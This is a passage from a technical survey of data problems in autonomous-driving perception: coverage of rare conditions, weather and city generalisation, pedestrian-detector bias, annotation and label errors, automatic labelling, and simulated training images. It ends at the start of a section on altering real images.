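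Changes that occur after data collection are harder to study because they take time, but one recent experiment suggests how they could cause problems. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined driving models that draw a map of the road around the car. One camera-only model, LTF, had been trained on earlier drives through most of the test locations. Its map of the road surface scored an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.634 for areas in view and 0.594 for areas that were hidden or outside the camera images. A copy of LTF trained on other streets scored only 0.396 for those hidden areas, so the first model must have drawn much of its map from memory. If a city replaces a junction with a roundabout, a model like this could plan for the old junction. The experiment did not include rebuilt roads, so it does not show how readily the camera images would override the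 memory.

### Why full coverage is out of reach

According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, training data must provide sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment. The six features in the stop-sign example allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and adding snow and distance, with four values each, would make 27,648. These combinations also occur very unevenly in ordinary driving. Suppose that 2% of images show heavy rain and 20% show darkness, while 5% of signs are half hidden and 1% are severely damaged. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together in one image in 500,000.

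Software testers faced the same combinatorial explosion earlier and settled for covering small groups of features. In pairwise coverage, every value of each feature must occur at least once with every value of each other feature. The stop-sign table has 183 such pairs. The three features with four values contribute 3 × 16 = 48, the three with three values contribute 3 × 9 = 27, and the nine mixed pairings contribute 9 × 12 = 108. Each image contains 15 pairs, one for each pairing of the six features, so a well-chosen set of 25 images, called a covering array, can contain all 183 if every pair is physically possible. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method relies on the assumption that most failures involve only a few features at once.

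That assumption may fail for a detector. The dataset could contain heavy rain in the dark, heavy rain on a half-hidden sign, and a half-hidden sign in the dark, but never all three together. The detector might handle each pair and still miss a half-hidden sign in heavy rain in the dark. The stop-sign features have 847 three-way combinations, and 25 images can contain at most 500 of them.

One example per pair is also very little to learn from. In ordinary software, two inputs with the same feature values often run through the same lines of code, so a single test can reveal a fault. But two images of dark, rainy junctions may differ in thousands of details that affect a detector. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) showed in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that combinatorial coverage can help select training sets that lead to robust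 models, but they used handwritten digits, which vary much less than streets.

A coverage figure also depends on how the team defines its features. *M3-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of models that answer questions about images, and it applies equally to stop-sign datasets. If a team merges rain and fog into one feature with 16 values, pairwise coverage guarantees every combination of rain, fog and light, whereas keeping them separate guarantees only every pair. Two datasets with "100% pairwise coverage" are therefore comparable only if their feature lists match.

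A coverage figure measures only the features that someone listed, so it cannot reveal gaps in others, such as snow in the stop-sign example. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) therefore requires a human expert to choose the features and rule out unrealistic combinations before the software counts anything.

In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies two checks to a dataset of simulated near-collisions between aircraft. It first compares the spread of the data with the operational design domain (ODD), then looks for missing combinations. The order matters because data added to correct the spread also changes which combinations are present. Images added to fill a missing combination also alter the spread, so a team may need to repeat both checks several times.

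### Night, rain, snow and fog

Controlled experiments show how much performance a detector loses when its training data lack a condition such as fog. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows the percentage of clear-weather mAP each detector lost.

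| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

The averages hide large differences between types of object. At night YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, lost 22% of its score for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. Trucks and buses were also much rarer than cars in the training images, which fits the average-loss argument. But people were only about twice as common as trucks, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation. The night images contain only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, so the truck figure is very uncertain.

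YOLO11m's result for missed pedestrians is more reliable because the night images contain 829 people. It found 55% of people by day and 36% at night, but the share of its "person" boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its confidence scores matched its actual accuracy slightly better at night than by day. That measure covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a detector can do well on it while missing many people.

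Mahin and colleagues changed the dataset along with the weather, so part of each loss may come from different cameras and streets. The results for fog suggest that this part was small, unless the foggy scenes happened to be easy, but they do not show that fog is harmless. In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), a camera-based system trained without fog or light snow had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. Radar versions stayed above 0.44 in every condition. Fog ranges from light haze to near-zero visibility, so a dataset described as including fog may contain only haze and lack dense fog.

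Newer networks have narrowed the weather gap considerably. DINOv2 is a vision network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the detector Faster R-CNN with and without DINOv2 as its backbone, the part that extracts features from an image. They trained both versions on driving images from clear days only. With DINOv2, mAP rose from 36% to 55% on clear nights, from 14% to 43% on rainy nights and from 34% to 51% in daytime fog.

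*GIFT* (2026) reports a similar comparison on street images with artificial noise, blur and weather. The two detectors scored almost the same on clean images, 42.2 for ordinary Faster R-CNN and 44.0 for the one with DINOv2. On the damaged images, they averaged 15.4 and 29.3. In artificial snow, ordinary Faster R-CNN failed almost completely, with a score of 2.2. The detector with the larger DINOv2 network still worked some of the time in snow, but its score of 25.2 was more than 40% below its clean score.

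### New cities

Road layouts, traffic rules and drivers' habits all differ between cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, which keeps to the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the scenarios. They then let copies of the policy drive among one another on a map of Singapore, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Success rose to over 90% without any recordings of Singapore drivers. The map, which is much cheaper to obtain than human driving data, supplied most of the missing knowledge.

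Camera-based planners also perform worse after such a move. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, which plans a path from camera images and was trained only on data from Boston. In Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.10% to 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The average distance from the human driver's path roughly doubled, from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Adapting the system during the test reduced the collision rates, but they remained 6 to 47 times the rate in Boston.

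Other policies transfer almost perfectly. *TerraZero* (2026) trained one by self-play on maps of American cities, where all traffic keeps to the right. In Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. It apparently learned to follow the lanes rather than to keep to one side. Unlike the Boston policy, it trained on several cities and did not imitate human drivers. Either difference could explain its success. The policies in both studies work from road layouts, so neither result shows that a camera system would recognise Singapore's lanes.

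Driving models can perform worse in districts missing from their training data, even in cities they have trained on. Poh and colleagues compared two versions of each model on the same recorded scenes. One version had trained mostly on drives through the same places, and the other on different districts of the same four cities. They scored each plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Without training drives through the test districts, three models with cameras lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points, while a model with no sensors lost 1.5. The average understates the danger because most of the loss came from complete failures. For DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

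Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found no such loss in *Driving on Memory*. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, one of the leading models, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues repeated the test with DiffusionDrive and LTF, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. However, Poh and colleagues used only recorded views, while Löwens and colleagues also used artificially rendered ones. In the comparison of districts, DrivoR lost 3.4 points, the least of the three camera-equipped models, but its complete failures still roughly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.5% of scenes. Better models still seem to depend on familiar streets, but less than other models do.

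### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Children are the clearest example of a group that pedestrian detectors miss more often. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 24% of the adults and 44% of the children. At night, these figures rose to 38% and 63%.

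Detectors that were better overall did not have a smaller gap between their miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults but 26% of children, a difference of 21 percentage points, about the same as the average for all eight detectors. Greater accuracy meant that many fewer children were missed, but they were still about five times as likely as adults to be missed.

Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that size is part of the cause, because children take up fewer pixels, which makes them harder to detect. Children are also rare, at 3% of the labelled pedestrians in the test images, and are probably rare in training data too. The study does not separate these two explanations, but comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image could. If the gap in detection disappeared, a higher-resolution camera might help more than additional images of children.

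The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The same eight detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of them did miss light-skinned pedestrians more often by a statistically significant margin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned pedestrians in low light. The studies used different detectors and measures, so neither establishes whether a new system would detect one group less reliably.

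Experiments that remove a group from the training data show the effect of a gap more directly. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) did this for face detection, using 16,256 images labelled for perceived ethnicity. Performance was notably lower on the faces of Black people, and leaving them out of training increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. Pedestrian detectors rely on much more than the face, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

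Some of the affected groups are ones people would not ordinarily think to list. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at detecting people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight elbows. Side views matter most for safety because they usually show someone crossing the road.

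The result for elbows is hard to explain by rarity, since 75% of the pedestrians in the test images had straight elbows. The proportions may have been different in the detectors' training data, or a straight-armed figure may have a less distinctive outline. Counting examples would not have revealed this weakness, which the researchers found by measuring errors separately for each posture.

The detector with the fewest misses, a version of Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest bias for every attribute. Its developers had trained it on large, diverse datasets before specialising it for pedestrian detection. This result is encouraging for reducing posture bias, but neither of these pedestrian studies tested a detector with a backbone like DINOv2, so they do not show whether such networks would narrow the gap for children.

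### Do larger models make up for missing data?

Specialised training data can still improve results, despite the common objection that large models generalise well beyond their training examples. The results with DINOv2 support that objection, as do those with Grounding DINO, a large detector that finds objects from a description in words. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO reached an mAP of 34.3% on foggy street images without any training for that task. However, a method that combined it with a detector trained on driving images did consistently better.

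Pretraining does not always help. *U-SEG* (2026) tested DINOv2, a pretrained network, on assigning a class to every pixel of an image. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, it did worse than ResNet50, a much older network, despite longer training and several other attempts to improve it. On a more diverse dataset, even a small version of DINOv2 easily outperformed ResNet50. *U-SEG* attributes the poor result on Cityscapes mainly to the lack of diversity in its images. *GIFT* also warns that unconstrained training on a narrow dataset can damage the features that made a large network robust.

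How much a new setting differs from the training data also matters. Wang and colleagues cite results from the self-driving company Wayve, whose large models can drive in a new city without local recordings if the city is similar enough to those in their training data. The models still need local data for cities with distinctly different traffic.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) separates error caused by the limits of the chosen type of model from error caused by learning from a limited sample, a standard distinction in machine-learning theory that helps explain this pattern. A larger network can reduce the first kind of error, but it does not by itself supply the data missing from the sample. DINOv2 and Grounding DINO were larger, but they had also been trained on huge collections of other images, which very likely included the rain, snow and darkness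 missing from the driving data.

A carmaker that builds its detector on somebody else's pretrained network usually can't tell what is missing from the original training data. If its team had trained the detector from scratch, it could count its images of rainy nights and might find only 20. It usually has no such count for the pretrained network's data, where the images of rain may have been taken from a pavement rather than through a windscreen. Using the pretrained network may well make the detector safer, but the team needs its own images of rainy nights to check.

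## Errors in labels and sensor records

Images of rainy nights are useful for testing a detector only if their labels are right. One such scene might include a wet street with a tram at its stop, a woman riding an electric scooter out from behind a parked van, and a car crossing the junction ahead at 54 km/h. Sensors record the scene, and software lines up their records. Someone then writes rules for labelling it, people or programs apply the rules, and reviewers check the result. Several companies often share this work, known as annotation.

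The most detailed account of annotation errors comes from practitioners. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They identified 18 types of annotation error from 19 interviews, which lasted more than 50 hours in total.

### From the street to the dataset

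A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, so it measures different objects at slightly different moments. Datasets usually give a single time for all the bounding boxes in a sweep. An annotator who fits a box tightly around a moving car's lidar points marks where the car was when the laser hit it, which may not be where it was at the stated time. At 54 km/h, a difference of 30 milliseconds misplaces the box by 45 centimetres.

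*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) measures errors in the boxes drawn around vehicles in ten recordings from each of three datasets. For each vehicle, the researchers calculated a physically plausible path that fitted its lidar points over many frames, then compared the path with the original boxes. Some boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres. The errors were mainly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, and nearby vehicles were as badly affected as distant ones. The researchers chose the ten fastest recordings from one dataset, Argoverse 2, so the average error across that whole dataset is probably smaller than in those recordings. They had no independent measurement of the vehicles' true positions.

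*Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with drones whose colour and thermal images do not line up, so that a box drawn on one is misplaced on the other. The paper points out that most methods for coping with bad labels assume that many of the labels are good, whereas here every box is shifted.

Annotation guidelines must specify whether someone on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. One expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recalled this uncertainty. Another had worked with a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams. Longer guidelines are not necessarily better, since annotators may have to absorb 140 pages of them. A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), adds the example of a construction worker, whom some guidelines leave unclassified. A car must avoid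 hitting any of these people, but annotators often don't know what the labels are for. Some told a machine-learning expert that they could do better if they knew.

When a van hides half of a scooter rider, the annotator must decide whether to box the visible half or the whole person. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry. One expert warned that boxes that are too small cause trouble for collision avoidance. The researchers report that many annotation processes set a time limit, for example 20 seconds per image, and that guidelines did not always tell annotators whether to guess or to mark an object as unclear.

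Review catches some of these mistakes, but it is expensive. The companion paper reports that halving the rate of manual review left misclassifications in the unchecked data. One expert estimated that repairing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. Labelling rules also change during a project, and unless finished batches are corrected to match, the same label means different things in different parts of the dataset.

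More information is lost when work passes between companies. A carmaker's requirements may reach the annotators incomplete or altered, and the supplier sometimes returns the labels without a record of how it made them. The Swedish interviewees said they needed that record to judge whether the labels were reliable, and Heyn and colleagues conclude that it belongs in the safety case. A team that labels its own data may also lose information if it agrees on rules in meetings and never writes them down.

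### Eighteen types of error

Saeeda and colleagues sort the errors by three dimensions of data quality. The examples below come from their interviews or apply their definitions to the street scene.

| Dimension | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | The label doesn't record that a van hides half the rider |
| Completeness | Missing feedback loop | Nobody tells annotators about a mistake they keep making |
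| Completeness | Privacy and compliance omission | Unclear privacy rules lead a team to leave out sensitive images |
| Completeness | Edge-case omission | The guidelines do not cover people on scooters |
| Completeness | Selection bias | Most scenes are sunny |
| Completeness | Synchronisation and calibration issues | Two sensors put the same car in different places |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | A van gets the label "truck" |
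| Accuracy | Bounding-box errors | A box cuts off the rider's legs |
| Accuracy | Granularity mismatch | Annotators mark only a face when the rules ask for the whole head |
| Accuracy | Insufficient guidance | No rule covers objects in poor visibility |
| Accuracy | Bias-driven errors | Annotators accept whatever an automatic tool proposes |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators | Two people give the same vehicle different classes |
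| Consistency | Ambiguous instructions | The rules ask for "relevant" pedestrians without defining them |
| Consistency | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators don't know that the labels will train a braking system |
| Consistency | Misaligned hand-offs | A supplier passes on only part of the carmaker's rules |
| Consistency | Limited review and logging | No record shows who changed a label, or why |
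| Consistency | Lack of frameworks and standards | Every company follows its own guideline |
| Consistency | Cross-modality misalignment | A box fits the lidar points but misses the car in the image |

The list includes both wrong labels and the working conditions that produce them, such as a missing feedback loop, which was one of the two completeness problems that came up most often. This is useful to engineers looking for causes, and a carmaker's safety expert compared the list to a catalogue of failure modes. But it makes errors harder to count, because one badly drawn box could fall under bounding-box errors, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions at once.

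The researchers began with 64 candidate error types and dropped those mentioned three times or fewer, but a rarely mentioned error can still be dangerous. They relied on practitioners' accounts and did not measure how often each error occurs, how it affects a detector, or whether it has contributed to a crash.

### Counting errors in public datasets

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images relabelled, with many people judging each box. The original labels covered 896 pedestrians. They found another 97 that the original annotators had overlooked and 109 whose boxes were badly misplaced, together almost 19% of the enlarged total. This count includes only people at least 25 pixels tall whom the new annotators identified with high confidence. It also leaves out most of the "don't care" regions, where KITTI's annotators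 had deliberately left objects unlabelled. With a minimum height of 40 pixels, the share falls to about 13%.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger audit of several object classes in four datasets. Two of them, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original labels. Objects count as "large and clear" if they are at least 40 pixels tall and annotators were at least 80% sure of them.

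| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Large and clear | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | Large and clear | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

This audit also counted objects in the "don't care" regions, so the figure of 57.4% is not a rate of mistakes. Most of the missing objects were small. However, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, and many of these errors involved clearly visible objects close to the car. It also describes how an internal audit missed a motorcycle near the vehicle.

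*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) estimates that only 0.7% of the pedestrians in its images lack a label. The dataset's developers ran a detector over the test images and counted 230 people whom it found and the annotators had missed. They assumed that the detector had overlooked 30% of the unlabelled people, which gives 230 / 0.7, or about 329 missing labels among some 48,000 pedestrians. The 30% is probably too low, because people whom annotators overlook are likely to be harder than average for a detector to find too. The true number of missing labels would then be higher.

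### Errors that average out and errors that a detector learns

Label errors can occur completely at random, or their probability can depend on the class or on the individual example, as *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) explains. Suppose that p(x) is the probability that image x shows a pedestrian, and that annotators flip a share ε of all labels at random. With unlimited data and the usual loss function, a sufficiently flexible model learns

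q(x) = (1 − ε) · p(x) + ε · (1 − p(x)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · p(x)

If ε is 10%, the model gives an obvious pedestrian a probability of 90% instead of 100%. It is less confident than it should be, but its decisions remain correct because q(x) is above one half exactly when p(x) is. If annotators instead label everything correctly except people half hidden by vans, and overlook 80% of those people, the model learns to give them a probability of about 20%. Collecting more images with the same fault reinforces this error.

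Random omissions lie between these cases. If annotators overlook a quarter of all pedestrians at random, the model learns 0.75 · p(x) instead of the true probability p(x), and a blurred figure whose true probability of being a pedestrian is 60% gets 45%. These errors can't cancel out because every omission lowers the estimate.

EuroCity Persons tested the effects of label errors by corrupting its training labels. With the original labels, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average miss rate of 9.4%.

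| Change to the training labels | Share of boxes | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes deleted | 10% | 0.8 |
| Boxes deleted | 25% | 2.3 |
| False boxes added in random places | 20% | 0.0 |
| False boxes added in random places | 50% | 0.5 |
| False boxes added on things resembling pedestrians | 10% | 3.3 |
| Boxes moved by four pixels | 20% | 0.4 |
| Boxes moved by four pixels | 50% | 2.9 |

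Realistic false boxes, taken from the mistakes of another, partly trained detector, did far more damage than a much larger number of randomly placed ones. Random boxes have nothing in common for the detector to learn. Deleting boxes also did more harm than a shortage of data would explain. The miss rate was 11.7% when the detector was trained on all the images with a quarter of the boxes missing, compared with 10.0% when it was trained on only 75% of the data, correctly labelled. This is probably because training treated the unlabelled people as background.

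Training methods can undo much of the damage from random label errors. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, removed, misplaced and added bounding boxes in the KITTI driving dataset, each with a probability of 50%, and a car detector's average precision fell from 0.629 to 0.317. They then trained two networks side by side, each choosing the examples that the other learned from. Networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions, so labels that still fit badly after some training are more likely to be wrong, and the method skips them. Average precision recovered to 0.605. The method depends on the errors not following a consistent pattern, because the networks could learn that pattern too.

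In a workshop vote on annotation problems, the practitioners in the Swedish study ranked consistency first and gave pixel precision no votes. That fits the small effect of moving a fifth of the EuroCity boxes, but box accuracy matters more in some other uses. On aerial photographs of tiny objects, *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) found that box errors at a noise level of 30% cut a detector's score by nearly half, while missing labels at 60% lowered it by less than two points. Object size explains much of the difference between the aerial and EuroCity results for box errors. Moving a box that is 100 pixels square four pixels sideways and four pixels up leaves an intersection over union (IoU) with the original box of about 0.85. For a stop sign 16 pixels across, its size at 80 metres in the earlier example, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.39.

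### Wrong labels in verification data

Good verification data can reveal the errors that bad training labels cause in a detector, but if the verification labels are wrong, the test gives false results. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists three basic properties of test data: it is correctly labelled, representative and unseen during development.

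Suppose a verification set shows 1,000 pedestrians, and a detector must find 97% of them to pass. Annotators overlooked 50, most of them half hidden. The detector finds 940 of the 950 labelled pedestrians and 10 of the 50 unlabelled ones. It scores 940/950, or 98.9%, and passes, although it found only 95% of all the pedestrians and should have failed. The test also counts the 10 unlabelled pedestrians the detector found as false alarms.

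Wrong labels can also cause correct detections to be counted as failures. In another set, annotators label all 1,000 people but also mark 40 people on advertising posters as pedestrians. A detector that finds 980 of the real people and ignores every poster scores 980/1,040, or 94.2%. A worse detector that finds 960 real people and reports all 40 posters scores 96.2%. A team that trusted these scores would choose the second detector, which misses twice as many people and may cause the vehicle to brake for posters.

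Real scores can change much more. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors against both the original and the new KITTI labels. YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Rankings on the other datasets changed little. Much of the KITTI result comes from the "don't care" regions, so it mainly shows that detectors had learned which objects the dataset leaves out, even though a car still has to deal with them.

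Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the bounding boxes in Argoverse 2's validation data by distances similar to the errors they had found. A leading detector's average precision fell 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over a rival. Systematic shifts may be harder to notice than random ones. If every box in both the training and test data sits slightly ahead of its car, a detector that reproduces the shift will score well.

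Label errors also limit how small a failure rate a test can confirm. The earlier stop-sign calculation allowed one missed sign in 2,000, or 0.05%. If 0.7% of the signs in a verification set lacked labels, the estimated rate for pedestrians in EuroCity, the unlabelled signs would outnumber the permitted misses 14 to one. ISO/PAS 8800 accepts a measured rate of label errors as evidence of accuracy, but that rate must be well below the failure rate the test is meant to confirm.

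Jöckel and colleagues propose checking traffic-sign labels before using them to test a detector. Software flags the labels that a trained model rates as unlikely, and people correct those that are wrong. This takes much less work than checking every label, but it can bias the test in the detector's favour. If the model makes the same mistakes as the detector, the software will flag labels that disagree with the detector's output and miss wrong labels that match it.

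### Agreement is not truth

Teams often judge labels by having several people annotate the same images and comparing the results. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, but two people who label almost everything "pedestrian" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

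Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 figures. Both say "pedestrian" for 900 and "not a pedestrian" for 20. They disagree on the other 80, with each saying "pedestrian" for half of those. Observed agreement is 92%. Each says "pedestrian" 94% of the time, so pₑ is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. The annotators agree on most of the pedestrians, but of the 100 figures that at least one of them labeled "not a pedestrian", they agree on only 20. Kappa is not a percentage of agreement, although Saeeda and colleagues equate a kappa of 0.8 for their own coding of the interviews with 80% agreement. If two categories were equally common, a kappa of 0.8 would mean 90% agreement.

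Annotators can also agree closely and be wrong. If the guidelines exclude scooter riders from the pedestrian class, two careful annotators will both leave the woman unlabelled and reach a kappa of 1. Kappa also can't account for an object that neither of them noticed. Rare and ambiguous cases may have no definitive answer to compare with, which, according to Saeeda and colleagues, makes kappa hard to use where teams most need it.

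Penquitt and colleagues keep annotators' disagreements in the labels. At least 11 people judge each box, and the label records how many chose each class. A safety team could treat a figure that 6 out of 11 people call a pedestrian differently from one that all 11 do. For example, it could require the car to slow down for both but report the test results separately.

### Automatic labelling

Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of data, can propose labels for objects they were never specifically trained to find. Conventional detectors can also propose boxes, and the 2025 KITTI audit shows roughly how much work this saves. People took an average of 44 seconds to draw a box, and 11 people together took another 38 seconds to confirm that it showed a pedestrian. A box drawn by software needs only the confirmation, which saves about half the work if most proposals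 are right. But Penquitt and colleagues found that checks as crude as the 38-second one introduced more errors than they removed. Their most thorough check took 125 seconds per box, which reduces the saving to about a quarter.

Reviewers who see only the software's proposals cannot correct the errors it missed. Of 330 missing or misplaced pedestrian labels in the audit, one detector's proposals covered 186 and another's 260. Methods that use a foundation model also miss errors. In the 2026 audit, the best method for finding label errors in Cityscapes ranked Grounding DINO's unmatched detections by confidence. At the method's best setting, 28% of its proposals were real errors, and it found 44% of all errors.

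People also tend to accept suggested labels. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described annotators who over-trusted automatic tools and simply approved their labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured this tendency by comparing how people classified objects with and without a suggestion. Seeing the suggestion raised support for the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect on average for KITTI's road users. The risk therefore seems to depend on how easy the objects are to tell apart.

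The more serious problem is that a detector can learn the mistakes of the model that labelled its training data. Chadwick and Newman used an existing detector to label their own driving images, then trained a new detector on the result. The new detector had an average precision of 0.528 against automatic test labels, but only 0.302 against a hand-labelled subset. The subset may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap, but learning the first detector's mistakes would also produce such a gap. The training method that had almost completely repaired the random errors in KITTI raised the score on the hand-labelled images only to 0.327.

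Automatic labels can still be better than human ones when the software has more information. Chadwick and Newman's labelling system used a zoom camera to find distant vehicles that were tiny in the main camera's image, and Justo Miro and colleagues used earlier and later frames to correct boxes. A foundation model that receives only the same single image as the car's detector lacks this advantage. If both are built on the same pretrained network, they may well miss the same half-hidden people.

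Verification images need labels from people who have not seen the labels proposed by the software. Even then, the errors are not fully independent, because human annotators and labelling tools both often miss distant or partly hidden objects, as *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) observes. If a van partly hides a rider, for example, a later frame that shows her in full view is a better check than a second opinion on the same image.

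## Filling gaps with simulated and generated data

Careful labelling cannot help with scenes that nobody has recorded. For *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers in Wisconsin needed images of a pedestrian moving into the path of a van. They could not use a person, so they moved a dummy across the road on a wheeled cart. Everyday driving supplies few such scenes because the drivers of recording vehicles usually brake or swerve in time, so even the dangerous moments they record almost always end safely.

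There are far fewer aircraft, ships, trains and underwater vehicles than cars, so there is less to record. Teams also cannot ask an airline crew to land in dangerous weather just to collect images. They therefore fill some gaps with synthetic data, meaning images or other sensor records that software has altered or created.

### Finding runways at night

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Airbus to find the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft. Cameras on an aircraft had photographed runways at 27 American airports. Images of the same airport looked much alike, so the team trained on only 1,000 images, all taken by day at 19 of the airports. The team got another 10,000 images, covering 199 airports, from the commercial flight simulator X-Plane 12. Half of the simulated images were set at night.

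The team tested its detectors on real images from eight airports that were not in the training data. The table shows average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated images, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

A detector trained only on daylight images mostly failed at night, when lights outline the runway and its texture and colours change. The simulator's designers drew on their knowledge of how runways are lit, and the simulated images nearly tripled the night score without any real night images in training. By day, training on a mixture of real and simulated images beat training on real images alone by eight points, although some of that gain may come from the much larger number of airports in the mixture.

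The night score is still 23 points below the day score. Chigot and colleagues had too few real night images to train a detector, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the simulator and how much from the difficulty of seeing a runway in the dark.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Detectors trained on synthetic images often do worse on real ones. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, trace this gap to differences in the look of objects, the sensors, the backgrounds and the arrangement of scenes. Engineers commonly measure it with mAP, as *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) explains. If S(a, b) is the score of a detector trained on data a and tested on data b, a team can calculate two figures:

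training gap = S(real, real) − S(synthetic, real)

testing gap = S(a, synthetic) − S(a, real)

The training gap is how much performance a detector loses when a team trains it on synthetic images instead of real ones. In the Airbus project, the gap was one point in daytime, though the simulated set was ten times larger than the real one and the detector had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The testing gap is how much a synthetic test overstates a detector's real performance.

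Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which making synthetic images more varied narrowed the training gap more than making them more realistic. One method, domain randomisation, varies light, textures and backgrounds so widely that a real street becomes just another variation. Adding even a few real images often helps a great deal too. Researchers don't yet know why, but real images may stop a detector from relying on artefacts that occur only in synthetic ones.

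The order of training can also matter. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on synthetic images first and then on real ones gave higher accuracy than training on a mix of the two.

### Altering real images

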